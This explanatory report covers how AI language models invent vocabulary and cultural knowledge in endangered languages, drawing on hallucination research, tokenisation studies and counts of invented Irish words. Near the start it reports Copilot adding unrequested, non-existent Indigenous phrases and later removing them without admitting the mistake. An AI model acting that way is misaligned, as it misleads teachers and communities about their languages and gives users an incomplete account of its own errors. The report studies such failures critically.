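# Fabricated Words and Cultural Knowledge in AI Text for Endangered Languages

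## What counts as fabrication in an endangered language?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce text in and about languages that only a few elders still speak. Some of that text contains words no speaker knows or describes customs no community keeps. Fabrication is output that a model presents as real language or knowledge but that has no basis in the language or in the community's record.

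*What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education* (Alterator, Maddox and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from Australia. The researchers asked Copilot for a Welcome to Country, a ceremony in which the Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander owners of a place receive visitors. Copilot explained how a Welcome differs from an Acknowledgement of Country, a statement of respect that anyone may make. It then added phrases to the Acknowledgement that were supposedly in an Indigenous language. Nobody had asked for the phrases, and the words do not exist. When the researchers objected, Copilot removed the phrases but did not mention the error.

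A teacher who did not speak the language could hardly have told those phrases from real ones. The researchers do not name the language or the version of Copilot in their article. The language matters because a string of letters that means nothing in one of Australia's many Indigenous languages may be an ordinary word in another.

### How a model produces text

A language model predicts text. Its developers split an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Ross Perlin, co-director of the Endangered Language Alliance, calls this "auto-complete on steroids" in The Dial's *AI Won't Protect Endangered Languages* (2024).

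A language model usually generates a rare word in several pieces, and the word's probability is the product of the pieces' probabilities. If the model gives three successive pieces probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the word they spell has a probability of 0.1, whether or not anyone has ever used it. The model doesn't look the word up unless a developer has connected it to a dictionary or a search engine.

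*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model at this stage as a completion machine, which continues a text but does not necessarily give the user the response they want. Post-training is further training to make the model helpful, truthful and safe. It commonly has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the first model towards responses that the second scores highly. Post-training can also teach abstention, or declining to answer for lack of knowledge. But the finished chatbot still writes one token at a time, and Copilot produced its correct explanation of the two ceremonies by the same process as its invented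 phrases.

### Endangered and low-resource languages

UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003) calls a language endangered when its speakers use it less, use it in fewer settings and stop passing it on. Its best-known scale is based on which generations speak the language. A language is safe when people of all ages speak it, and "definitively endangered" when children no longer learn it at home and the youngest speakers are of their parents' generation. It is severely endangered when only grandparents and older generations speak it, and critically endangered when the youngest speakers are great-grandparents who no longer use it every day. A small community is always at risk, but a large one can be too. The document notes that children were no longer learning some languages with many thousands of speakers.

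"Low-resource" is a separate label, for languages with little of the digital text and other data that developers use to build language technology. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023) treats the shortage as relative to a task, so that being low-resource is not a property of a language. Researchers use the label loosely. In *ABAQUS*, an index of the resources available for 8,168 languages, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) found that researchers had applied it to 1,073 of them, ranging from languages with a few hundred speakers to languages with over a billion.

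*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) compares Cherokee and Kalaallisut, two low-resource languages in the same class for the amount of data available. Cherokee is also endangered, according to the reference work Ethnologue, and around 2,000 of the Cherokee Nation's 300,000 people speak it. Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, has about 50,000 speakers and is not endangered. Anyone who wants to check a model's Kalaallisut can turn to a government that works in the language. Far fewer people can check a model's Cherokee, and their number will shrink unless children learn the language.

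In *Not always about you*, Liu, Hatcher and colleagues (2022) sorted 163 languages that research abstracts had described as low-resource or under-resourced. Only 25 had few speakers and little outside support, while 99, including Bengali and Danish, were widely spoken and well supported. A general finding about "low-resource languages" may therefore rest mostly on languages whose future is secure, which affects how far one can trust it.

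### Hallucination and confabulation

Computer scientists usually call false or unsupported output hallucination. Huang and colleagues divide it into two types. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or has no support in them. One of their examples is the claim that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied or contradicts itself. For example, a summary may place the source of the Nile in a mountain range when the original text placed it in the Great Lakes region. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a recent survey, uses the same division.

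Invented words can be errors of faithfulness or of factuality. *Synthetic Fluency* (Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2025), a study of machine translation into Irish, counts them as failures of faithfulness because a translation has a source text it should match. Copilot was not translating, so its phrases are more naturally treated as factuality errors. They falsely imply that some people speak this way.

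In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reject this classification. They define hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the user's input, and treat truth about the world as a separate matter. Under this definition, a model that repeats an error from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. They separate the two because people may dispute what is true, whereas the training data provide a reference point internal to the model. The remedies also differ, since abstaining prevents hallucination but adds no knowledge.

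That definition may suit an engineer looking for the source of a fault, but it suits a speaker less well, because a non-existent word that a model picked up from a badly translated web page is still not part of the language. Relying on published facts has the opposite weakness. Huang and colleagues use "factual fabrication" for claims that nobody can verify against established knowledge, but in a mainly oral culture, much true knowledge is in no source that an outsider could consult. A strict evaluator might mark a real place name as invented because it is not on any map. The standard for fabrication therefore has to include what community members know and remember.

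Confabulation is a psychiatric term for false memories that a person produces without meaning to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer it to hallucination because a hallucination is a false perception, and there is no evidence that language models consciously perceive anything. Other researchers use the word more narrowly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) defines confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change when the same question is run with a different random seed. Castilho and colleagues use the term only for invented words that look plausible under the rules of Irish word formation, such as *tendeann*, which ChatGPT 4.0 made by adding a correct Irish verb ending to the English "tend".

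A model that gives the same non-existent word every time is confabulating in the Irish sense but not in the other technical sense. The Irish sense is more useful for endangered languages because it covers invented words that follow the language's rules, which learners are least likely to catch.

### Four kinds of content at risk

A model can fabricate vocabulary, genealogy, oral history or customary practice. Each has its own standard of truth and its own people who can confirm it.

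A claim about vocabulary is true if speakers use the form, or would recognise it, with the meaning given. A claim that gives a real word the wrong meaning is therefore as false as one that invents a word. Fluent speakers or a dictionary can confirm a word, but Massoud and Ahmadi found a listed dictionary for only 2,916 languages, about 36 per cent of their total. Seke, spoken by about 700 people from five villages in northern Nepal, had neither a dictionary nor an agreed writing system when Perlin wrote about it in The Dial. For a language in that position, only speakers can confirm a word. Finding a word in a good dictionary is strong evidence that it exists, but a word may be absent only because the compiler missed it.

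A model can fabricate genealogy as well as words. Reconciliation Australia's *Acknowledgement of Country and Welcome to Country* includes a biography of Paul Girrawah House, who gave the Welcome at the opening of the federal parliament in 2022. He identifies as a descendant of, among others, Onyong, also known as Jindoomang, from Weereewaa (Lake George). A model could write a similar sentence about anybody, complete with an alias and a place name. The sentence is true only if the line of descent exists, as the people concerned reckon kinship, and their families are the first people to ask. Written registers can help, though colonial officials often recorded Indigenous families poorly. Fluency in the language doesn't help a reader detect a false ancestor, because the error breaks no linguistic rule, whereas an invented word might.

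Suppose a model writes that a certain people tell of a flood that drove them from their old village. This makes two claims. The first is that the flood happened, which archaeologists or geologists may be able to test. The second is that these people tell this story, which only its recognised tellers, or recordings of them, can confirm. A traditional account may be mistaken about the flood and still be genuine oral history. But if these people don't tell the story, the model has fabricated it, even if there happened to be a flood.

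A statement about customary practice is true if the community does, or did, what it describes. Such a statement can easily be too general to be true, since neighbouring peoples may differ and customs change. Authorities can also word the same rule differently. The Australian government's page *Welcome to Country or Acknowledgement of Country* allows only the Traditional Owners or Custodians of the land where the event takes place to give a Welcome. Reconciliation Australia also allows Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people who have those owners' permission. A model that repeats either version has a real source for it. It can also be unclear whose word should count. Where several peoples identify as custodians of the same area, the government advises a form of Acknowledgement that names none of them.

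Vocabulary is the easiest of the four to measure, because an evaluator can go through a text word by word and count. This is probably one reason published figures cover words far more often than ancestors or ceremonies.

### Dialect, spelling, coinage and protocol

A form that one speaker finds unfamiliar is not necessarily fabricated, because it may be ordinary in another dialect. The dialects of Seke, for example, may differ as much as British and American English do. Liu and colleagues note that individual speakers also differ, and they regard variation as part of a living language, not a problem to solve. One speaker's "we don't say that" is therefore evidence against a word, but not proof that it is fabricated. The test is whether any group of speakers uses the word, and finding out can mean asking in more than one village.

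Spelling differences also cause false alarms. Nigatu and colleagues spell the name of the Mohawk language Kanien'kéha, while Liu and colleagues spell it Kanyen'kéha. A program that checks words against a list containing only one of these spellings would reject the other. The problem is worse for languages with no standard spelling, and Liu and colleagues imagine a community that has inherited eight competing systems from visiting linguists and anthropologists. Reading the word aloud to a speaker will often resolve the doubt, because the speaker can recognize a known word however it is spelled.

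Deliberate coinage is harder to separate from fabrication, because a newly coined word is also one that nobody has used yet. Irish needs many new words. Silicon Republic reports that the language is short of digital data and that UNESCO classifies it as "definitely endangered", yet it has its own schools and broadcasters. Demand for terms grew greatly when an Irish-language radio station opened in 1972 and a television station in 1996, according to *Term planning in a lesser-used EU language* (2025).

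Borrowing is one way to meet such a need. An English–Irish dictionary of 1959 translated "zoo" as *gairdín ainmhithe*, "garden of animals", and by 1977 another dictionary had *zú*. Both *zú* and *tendeann* adapt an English word to Irish form. But Irish speakers took up *zú* and lexicographers recorded it, whereas ChatGPT 4.0 used *tendeann* as if it were already an established Irish word. Speakers can refuse a new word that someone openly proposes, but they get no such chance when a model puts one into a finished translation without marking it as new. Castilho and colleagues raise the possibility that such words will influence Irish over time. If speakers knowingly adopted one, it would become a word like any other, but the original output would still have been inaccurate.

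Breaching cultural protocol is a different wrong from fabrication. Cultural protocol is a community's rules on who may tell, perform or share a piece of knowledge, and a true statement can break them. In one project that Nigatu and colleagues cite, researchers recorded 24 hours of Kanien'kéha speech for a speech corpus. Community members told them that it would be inappropriate to use the voices of speakers who had died. The researchers kept 3.46 hours, all from one man, and left out the rest, though it contained nothing false.

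The words of a ceremony can be accurate even when the speaker has no permission to say them. The Australian Institute of Architects' *Protocols for Welcomes to Country and Acknowledging Country* (2025) reserves the Welcome to Country for the Traditional Custodians of the land, who alone have the "Cultural Authority" to give it. If a model wrote a Welcome in flawless language and a teacher from elsewhere read it out, every word would be real, but nobody with the right to welcome the visitors would have done so.

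The words in Copilot's phrases were invented, and Alterator and colleagues also judged their use a serious breach of protocol. Better data might replace a false word with a true one, but it makes the exposure of restricted knowledge worse, because more accurate output reveals more. A custodian who is not allowed to discuss a story with outsiders may also be unable to tell them whether a model's version is right.

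## Why do models invent words and facts when they lack data?

A model that has seen little of a language still computes a probability for every possible next token, so it can always write something. What it writes is likely to be wrong for several reasons. Each word or fact occurs rarely in the training text, and the model has to write unfamiliar words in small pieces. It also fills gaps by borrowing from larger languages, and it can build words that follow the rules of word formation but that people don't use. Developers also score models in ways that reward guessing. Researchers have observed models borrowing and building words in Irish, but the evidence for the other causes comes mostly from simulations, large languages or mathematical argument.

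### Facts that the training text mentions once

A model can learn a grammatical ending from hundreds of different words and apply it correctly to a word that wasn't in its training data. It can't work out a birthday this way, because one person's birthday can't be predicted from other people's. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

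Their explanation starts with pretraining, the first pass over raw text. Text about births usually gives dates, so a model trained to predict it will tend to give a date too, even for a person whose birthday it has never seen. Nothing in its training favours one date over another, so it spreads its probability over the whole year, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong. This would happen even if every sentence in the training text were true, and false sentences add more errors.

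Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the simpler task of sorting plausible statements into valid and invalid ones. Half the statements come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting by accepting only the statements to which it assigns a probability above a set threshold. They prove that a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will sort about half of them wrongly, so nearly all the birthdays it writes will be false.

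The remaining problem is to estimate how often a model will face a fact it has never seen. Here they use an idea of Alan Turing's. If most of the species in a naturalist's net have turned up only once, the next catch is quite likely to be a new species. In the same way, the share of training statements whose fact occurs exactly once, called the singleton rate, estimates how often an unseen fact will come up. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first tied hallucination to this rate, and the 2025 paper extended the result to models that answer questions and may abstain. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. The full bound, which holds with at least 99 per cent probability, is:

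error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training statements, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's confidence departs from the truth, and pretraining tends to make it small. The bound assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, independently of the other answers, and that this answer can be written in only one way. It also assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training text.

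### One hundred genealogical facts

Suppose a model's training text contains 100 statements of the form "X's mother was Y", and 40 of them give a fact that appears only once in the text, so the singleton rate is 40 per cent. If the correction terms were negligible, a base model would name the wrong mother in at least 40 per cent of its answers to such questions.

The model can still get those 40 people right, because the proof, in the supplement to the same team's *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), allows a model to memorise every fact it has seen, even once. The errors fall on people whose mothers the text never mentions, and the 40 single mentions only help to estimate how often such people come up. The singleton rate is also a share of all statements, not of distinct facts. If the text holds 100 facts, 40 stated once and 60 stated three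 times each, it contains 220 statements and the singleton rate is 18 per cent.

The 40 per cent figure is only an illustration, because the theorem guarantees nothing with so few statements. At N = 100, the term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N is about 6.3, which pushes the bound far below zero. The term drops below 0.4 only at about 65,000 statements, which is probably more than anyone has written about kinship in most small communities.

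The relationship seems to hold in smaller collections. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran controlled simulations in which hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. In a corpus of only about 5,000 examples, giving extra weight to 312 of them, about 6 per cent, halved hallucination in some cases but made the models less well calibrated. A real community's genealogies would fit the simulations' assumptions less neatly.

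Some departures from the assumptions would help the model. For example, siblings share a mother, so it could infer some answers it had never seen. Multiple names for one ancestor would make the task harder. Onyong was also known as Jindoomang, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact can take several forms. Copying distorts the estimate. If ten websites reproduce one family tree, none of its facts counts as a singleton, yet the model has learned nothing about families outside that tree. And if a community passes on its genealogies only by reciting them, the singleton rate of its written texts can't be used to estimate how many of those genealogies the model has missed.

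The bound does not make fabrication inevitable in a finished chatbot, because it applies only to models that remain calibrated in the way pretraining encourages. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, also calls hallucination avoidable because models can abstain.

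### Rare words

Vocabulary is partly arbitrary. A model cannot work out from the rules of Irish that *gaoth* means "wind", whereas the rules for forming plurals apply to many nouns. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, describe a way to measure how much a model relies on memorising an example. Researchers train the model with and without the example and compare how often each version gets it right. A large gap means that the model had to memorise the example because the rest of the data did not supply the answer. By this measure, a word stem that occurs in a single text should score high, and a common ending should score close to zero. A model trained on a little text in an endangered language could therefore learn many of its endings but miss most of its stems.

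The Irish study by Castilho and colleagues indirectly supports this explanation. In a pilot test, scientific and medical texts, which had more unfamiliar terms, led to invented words, while general news did not. However, the study did not measure how often each term occurred in the training data. *PhantomBench* (2026) provides stronger evidence of a link with rarity. It found that the rarer a concept is in the pretraining data, the more likely a model is to fabricate information about it, and that models behave much the same way with concepts that do not exist. Extending this finding from rare concepts to the whole vocabulary of a rare language is an inference.

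Adding the missing facts after pretraining is also difficult. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites experiments by Gekhman and colleagues in which models learned new facts during fine-tuning more slowly than facts consistent with their existing knowledge. Learning the new facts could then make the models hallucinate more about the old ones. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot on a small language's word list may run the same risk.

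### Words in small pieces

Before training a model, developers build its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes. It finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. English and a few other languages supply most of the sample, so most of the tokens are words and word parts from those languages, as *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains. The tokeniser usually splits words from a small language into shorter pieces.

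How short the pieces are depends heavily on the script. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) compares token counts for the same texts in 111 languages, using the Qwen3-30B-A3B tokeniser. Odia, an Indian language with its own script, needs about ten times as many tokens as English. Hindi has plenty of digital text but still needs over four times as many, far more than many Latin-alphabet languages with less text. An endangered language written in Latin letters may therefore be split into fairly few tokens.

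Splitting words into pieces could encourage invention because each piece is another chance to go wrong. If a model picks the right piece nine times out of ten, it will get a two-piece word right 81 per cent of the time and a six-piece word only 53 per cent. The pieces can also combine in ways that no speaker uses, whereas a model whose tokens were all whole words could misuse a word but not invent one.

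There is some evidence that splitting words into tokens can cause errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Models of this kind process the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1 counts correctly because it spells the word out in its reasoning before it answers, so a model can overcome this problem.

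Results from small languages are less clear than the mechanism suggests. *Improving Neural Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages with Multilingual Transfer Learning* (2022) reports on translation into ten Indigenous languages using tokenisers built for larger languages. In translation from Spanish to Bribri, a language of Costa Rica, tokens averaged 3.43 characters in Spanish and 1.21 in Bribri, so Bribri words were split almost into single letters. The translations still beat the best earlier results.

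Better ways of splitting words into tokens can still help. *When Every Token Counts* (2024) reports accuracy gains of up to 10 per cent on tasks that include classifying and generating text. Splitting words between stem and ending has a more mixed record in the research that *MoVoC* (2025) reviews. These results measure accuracy and translation quality, not how often models invent words. Small tokens plausibly lead to invented words, but this is still an inference.

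### Borrowing from larger languages

Developers usually train one model on many languages, so the languages share tokens and much of the model's internal processing. This sharing is often useful. The Bribri translator depended on it, because its developers started from a model trained on larger languages. But sharing also lets the model fill gaps in a smaller language with material from a larger one. Suppose a small language and its large relative have similar grammar and many similar words. After a given phrase, the large language's noun may have appeared thousands of times in the training data and the small language's noun never. The model will then tend to give the large language's noun a higher probability, perhaps with one of the small language's endings attached.

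The Irish study found models borrowing from English in this way. ChatGPT 4.0 Mini, the smaller of the two models, added Irish endings to the English noun "fan" and the verb "simulate", producing *fanaithe* and *simulaíonn*. Both models also respelled English words by Irish rules when Irish already had its own term, which Castilho and colleagues call "lazy Gaelicisation". For example, Mini wrote *blaide* for "blades" instead of the correct word, *lanna*.

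The models were translating from English, so they may have taken these stems from the source text rather than from their training. Irish also has no close relative that is much larger, so the study can't show whether a model would draw on one. GPT-3 has substituted related languages for smaller ones, but that doesn't show what mechanism caused the substitution.

Models may similarly carry customs from one culture into text about another. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) cites research in which models responded to Arabic prompts with ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne instead of culturally appropriate choices. Because Arabic has a vast written record, models seem likely to do worse with a community that has almost none, though this is an extrapolation.

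### New words from real parts

English has "arrival" and "refusal", but not "explainal". The rules of word formation allow many words that nobody uses, and a learner has to find out which ones are real. If a language has 500 known stems and 20 endings that form new words, the rules allow 10,000 combinations. Speakers may use only a fraction of these, and a small body of text will contain even fewer. A form missing from the text may be a real word that didn't come up or one that nobody uses, and the text gives a model little way to tell which.

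For "we sequenced", ChatGPT 4.0 took the Irish noun *sraith* ("series"), softened its first consonant as the past tense requires, and added the correct ending for "we". The result, *shraitheamar*, is a well-formed past tense of a verb that does not exist. Mini translated "windmill" as *gaothmhoill*, correctly joining the word for "wind" to *moill*, which looks like the English "mill" but means "delay".

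Castilho and colleagues found that 15 of ChatGPT 4.0's 21 invented words (71 per cent) were nouns or verbs that followed Irish rules, compared with 21 of Mini's 52 (40 per cent). Some of the rest were easy to spot, such as *aknowimid* for "you know", which contains a letter that the Irish alphabet lacks. The more capable model thus invented fewer words, but a larger share of them resembled real Irish. The comparison covers only two models and three texts, but it fits a wider pattern. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that the errors of early language models were easier to detect because those models often wrote nonsense.

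Word-building is the cause with the most direct support in a small language, because researchers can see the real parts in the invented word. They can only infer from the output how the model came to combine them. The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers wanted to collect inventions, so they told the models to translate everything except names and to try again if a word stayed in English. A model with no Irish term for "nacelle", the housing of a wind turbine's machinery, could hardly comply without guessing.

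### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks data, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of models discourage this. Suppose a test asks for a word in an endangered language, and the model's best guess has a 5 per cent chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should guess, however small its chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing scores 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 on average, so abstaining is better.

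With a penalty of L points for an error, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence when the penalty is 1, above 75 per cent when it is 3, and above 90 per cent when it is 9.

Few tests impose such a penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

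*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows how much the scoring method can affect a comparison between models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, but with a penalty of one point per error it would score −56.2 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini reached 21.8 per cent accuracy and o4-mini 20.2 per cent, so abstaining had reduced GPT-5-mini's correct answers as well as its errors.

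These figures show that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not how much fabrication the reward has caused. Measuring that would require training the same model under both kinds of scoring. The tests also did not use endangered languages, but the arithmetic is the same in every language, and the penalty matters most where a guess has little chance of being right.

Castilho and colleagues also tried Copilot and Gemini, but left both out of the main study because their output was wordy and they often refused to translate. That was sensible for a study of invented words, but a ranking of translation systems that counted every refusal as a failure would push developers towards systems that invent words.

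## How often do models invent or misuse vocabulary?

In the Irish study's pilot test, models translated ordinary news without inventing any words. In another test, which used sentences as plain as "The driver starts the tractor", a different model put invented words into at least about one in six Irish sentences. The rate depends on the language, the model, the text and how researchers count. The most detailed counts are for Irish. Tests that cover many smaller languages mostly mark answers right or wrong and don't distinguish invented words from real words in another language.

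### Five words in 1,419 language varieties

In *Do All Minority Languages Look the Same to GPT-3?*, Nguyen and Anderson (2023) tested GPT-3, the model on which OpenAI built the first ChatGPT. They took the words for "eye", "fire", "sun", "moon" and "water" from lists that linguists use to compare basic vocabulary. The lists covered 1,419 language varieties, with some dialects counted separately. They asked a version called text-davinci-002 to translate them in both directions, for example to give the Hawaiian for "moon" and to explain what *mahina* means.

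Translating in one direction, GPT-3 got none of the five words right in 1,209 varieties (85 per cent) and all five right in only 20. In the other direction, it got none right in 1,272 and all five right in 29. The paper labels these results "forms correctly translated" and "meanings correctly translated", so it is not entirely clear which result belongs to which direction, but the two are close. GPT-3 gave 481 correct answers out of 7,095 in the first direction and 366 in the second, or about 7 and 5 per cent. The word lists were online when OpenAI trained the model, and 176 of them were in Wikipedia, so GPT-3 may well have seen many of these words.

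Many of the wrong answers were real words from other languages. Asked for the Hawaiian word for "moon", GPT-3 gave the Portuguese word *lua*, although it correctly translated the Hawaiian word, *mahina*, when the researchers supplied it. It also tended to give words from larger languages in the same family, most often Indonesian for Austronesian languages and Swahili for Niger-Congo languages. Nguyen and Anderson noticed the foreign words while reading the answers, but they do not report how many wrong answers were foreign words and how many belonged to no language. The 85 per cent is therefore a failure rate, and the rate of invention could be much lower.

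The researchers then asked GPT-3 to translate its own answers back into English. The back-translations matched the original meaning 1,530 times (22 per cent), three to four times as often as the answers themselves had been correct. Anyone who checked GPT-3's words this way would have accepted many wrong ones.

GPT-3 did worst when asked which language a word came from. For 1,350 varieties, it identified none of the five words. It assigned most words from Pama-Nyungan, the largest family of Australian languages, to Dinka, which is spoken in South Sudan. Other answers included Sindarin, a language J. R. R. Tolkien invented for his novels. In 40 cases GPT-3 generated the false claim that a real word did not exist, which is also fabrication. A learner using the model to check a grandparent's word could have concluded that the grandparent was wrong.

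Five words are a small sample of a language, and the model dates from 2022. But speakers use these words constantly, so a model that lacks them probably lacks the rest of the vocabulary too.

### Invented words in Irish translations

Castilho and colleagues counted 73 invented nouns and verbs in ChatGPT's translations of two science articles and a TED talk. The rate was 0.86 per 1,000 tokens for ChatGPT 4.0 and 2.14 for Mini. These were probably OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, since the conference's record of the paper spells the names "GPT-4.o" and "GPT-4.o Mini". At the time, ChatGPT switched people to Mini after they had sent 50 messages within three hours, so the rate of invented words could rise in the middle of a task.

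Only ten of the inventions were verbs. In a sentence about how triplets of DNA letters code for amino acids, ChatGPT 4.0 translated "code" as *códálann*. The word combines the real noun *cód* ("code"), the syllable *-ál-*, which follows the pattern of real verbs such as *tástálann* ("tests"), and the correct present-tense ending *-ann*. For the same sentence, Mini left out the middle syllable and wrote *códann*, which is also well formed but, like *códálann*, is not an Irish verb.

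*Athsraitheadh* is less successful. ChatGPT 4.0 combined *ath-* ("re-"), *sraith* ("series") and *-eadh*, which turns a verb into a noun, to make a word meaning something like "resequencing". Irish normally softens the consonant after such a prefix, which would give *athshraitheadh*, but the model left it unchanged. A careful reader could suspect this word from its spelling alone, but could reject *códálann* only by knowing that Irish has no such verb.

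The rates per 1,000 tokens probably understate how often a reader would meet an invented word. The researchers left out adjectives and adverbs for lack of space and time, and they seem to have counted each invented form once, however often it appeared. Mini used *gaothchumhachta*, a compound of "wind" and "power", nine times for "turbine" and used its plural six times, but the paper's lists of well-formed nouns add up to the published total of 19 when each form is counted once.

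The token counts look odd. The three texts have 225 sentences and a stated 24,194 tokens, or about 108 tokens per sentence, several times the length of a normal English sentence. The figures may be character counts, in which case the rates would be roughly 5 and 13 per 1,000 words. Counting by sentence avoids this problem. ChatGPT 4.0 produced one new invented form for every 11 sentences, and Mini produced one for about every four.

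The researchers chose these texts to make the models invent words, which ordinary news had not done, so the rates apply to technical translation and would be far too high for everyday Irish from the same models. The count also depends on the date of the reference works. The correct Irish for "nacelle" is *naoisil*, but the national terminology database constantly adds words, and the researchers think this one may be newer than the model's training data.

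### Could the invented words enter Irish?

Castilho and colleagues ask whether people who often meet such words in machine-written text might start to write or even speak Irish differently, but they leave the question open. One reason to take it seriously is that many of the inventions resemble what learners do when they borrow an English word or mix the two languages, so a learner who already says something similar has little reason to doubt a model's version. Irish also has many new speakers whose usage doesn't follow any traditional dialect, and the researchers cite a warning by Nic Fhlannchadha and Hickey that the spread of this kind of Irish could erode vocabulary and grammar.

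They also consider the more hopeful possibility that models could help fill gaps in technical vocabulary. ChatGPT 4.0 produced three words that they call "good" confabulations, for terms that had no official Irish translation. One was *micririaltóir* for "microcontroller", which combines a correct prefix with a real noun. But *rialtóir* is a person who controls something, and a device would be a *rialtán*. A terminology committee would probably have caught this error before publishing the word.

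The study has no evidence on whether anybody has adopted an invented word, and it calls for research into how speakers react to them. It predicts that the effect will depend on how people use the models. The inventions clustered in technical subjects, which limits their reach, but even fluent speakers may not know the right terms in those subjects.

### Plain sentences and a newer model

A later test suggests that models can invent words even when the text is simple. In *Grammar Engineering Meets LLMs*, Lam and Uí Dhonnchadha (2026) examined whether a language model could help linguists who build computer grammars. They had gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for public download in 2025, translate 50 sentences from Cantonese into Irish. The sentences come from a standard set that began with a tractor manual and covers basic constructions such as questions, negation and comparison.

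Two annotators judged whether translations of 50 sentences were faithful to the original and whether they were fluent Irish. Depending on the language of the instructions, 8 to 12 per cent were faithful, 18 to 22 per cent were fluent, and only 6 to 8 per cent (three or four sentences) were both. When the researchers ignored invented words, the share of fluent translations rose to between 36 and 40 per cent, so invented words were the only fault that kept about nine of the 50 from being fluent. Other translations may have contained invented words along with other faults.

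The contrast with the Irish news pilot has several possible explanations. The model was different, and it was translating from Cantonese, which it also handled poorly, as only 32 to 34 per cent of its translations from Irish into Cantonese were fluent. Cantonese also leaves tense and gender unstated where Irish needs them, which the researchers suggest is one reason for the low faithfulness scores. Annotators' agreement on faithfulness was also only moderate when the instructions were in Cantonese. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that models invent words only when a text is full of technical terms.

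### DeepSeek in Koryak

Irish has dictionaries, schools and a terminology database. Koryak, a language of Kamchatka in the Russian Far East, has fewer than 2,500 speakers left. Glottolog lists Koryak as "shifting", with very few child speakers, though this may vary from place to place.

CNews' *Может ли ИИ спасти вымирающий язык?* (2026) ("Can AI save a dying language?") reports that a researcher at Kamchatka State University's laboratory of linguistic anthropology had the chatbot DeepSeek try to speak Koryak. The university announced the outcome in July 2026 and said it fell far short of the headlines about AI saving languages. The experiment started from the idea that people readily credit chatbots with human qualities. The university considers this an illusion, because in its view chatbots only calculate probabilities and do not think or understand.

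This is a university's assessment of its own experiment, and it doesn't include a rate of invented or misused words. Comparing DeepSeek's Koryak with ChatGPT's Irish would require knowing what the researcher asked for, how much text DeepSeek wrote and how many of its words Koryak speakers recognised. The result does fit the pattern in other small languages.

### Tests of newer models

*ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) is a much larger version of the word-list test. It tests how well models translate single words into and out of 2,746 languages. The average is about 4,800 words per language, though a few large languages pull that figure up. Three harder tasks cover fewer languages. One supplies a sentence as context, and the other two measure how well a model handles individual words while translating whole sentences. The scoring accepts a correct word with a different ending or with extra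 text around it.

All six leading multilingual models that Chang and Bafna tested struggled. In one example, a model translated "win" into Basque as *ganar*, which is Spanish, instead of *aurrea hartu*. GPT-3 made the same kind of error with Hawaiian. An invented word would also have scored zero, as would a good synonym missing from the dictionary, so these scores, like the GPT-3 figures, don't show how often models invent words.

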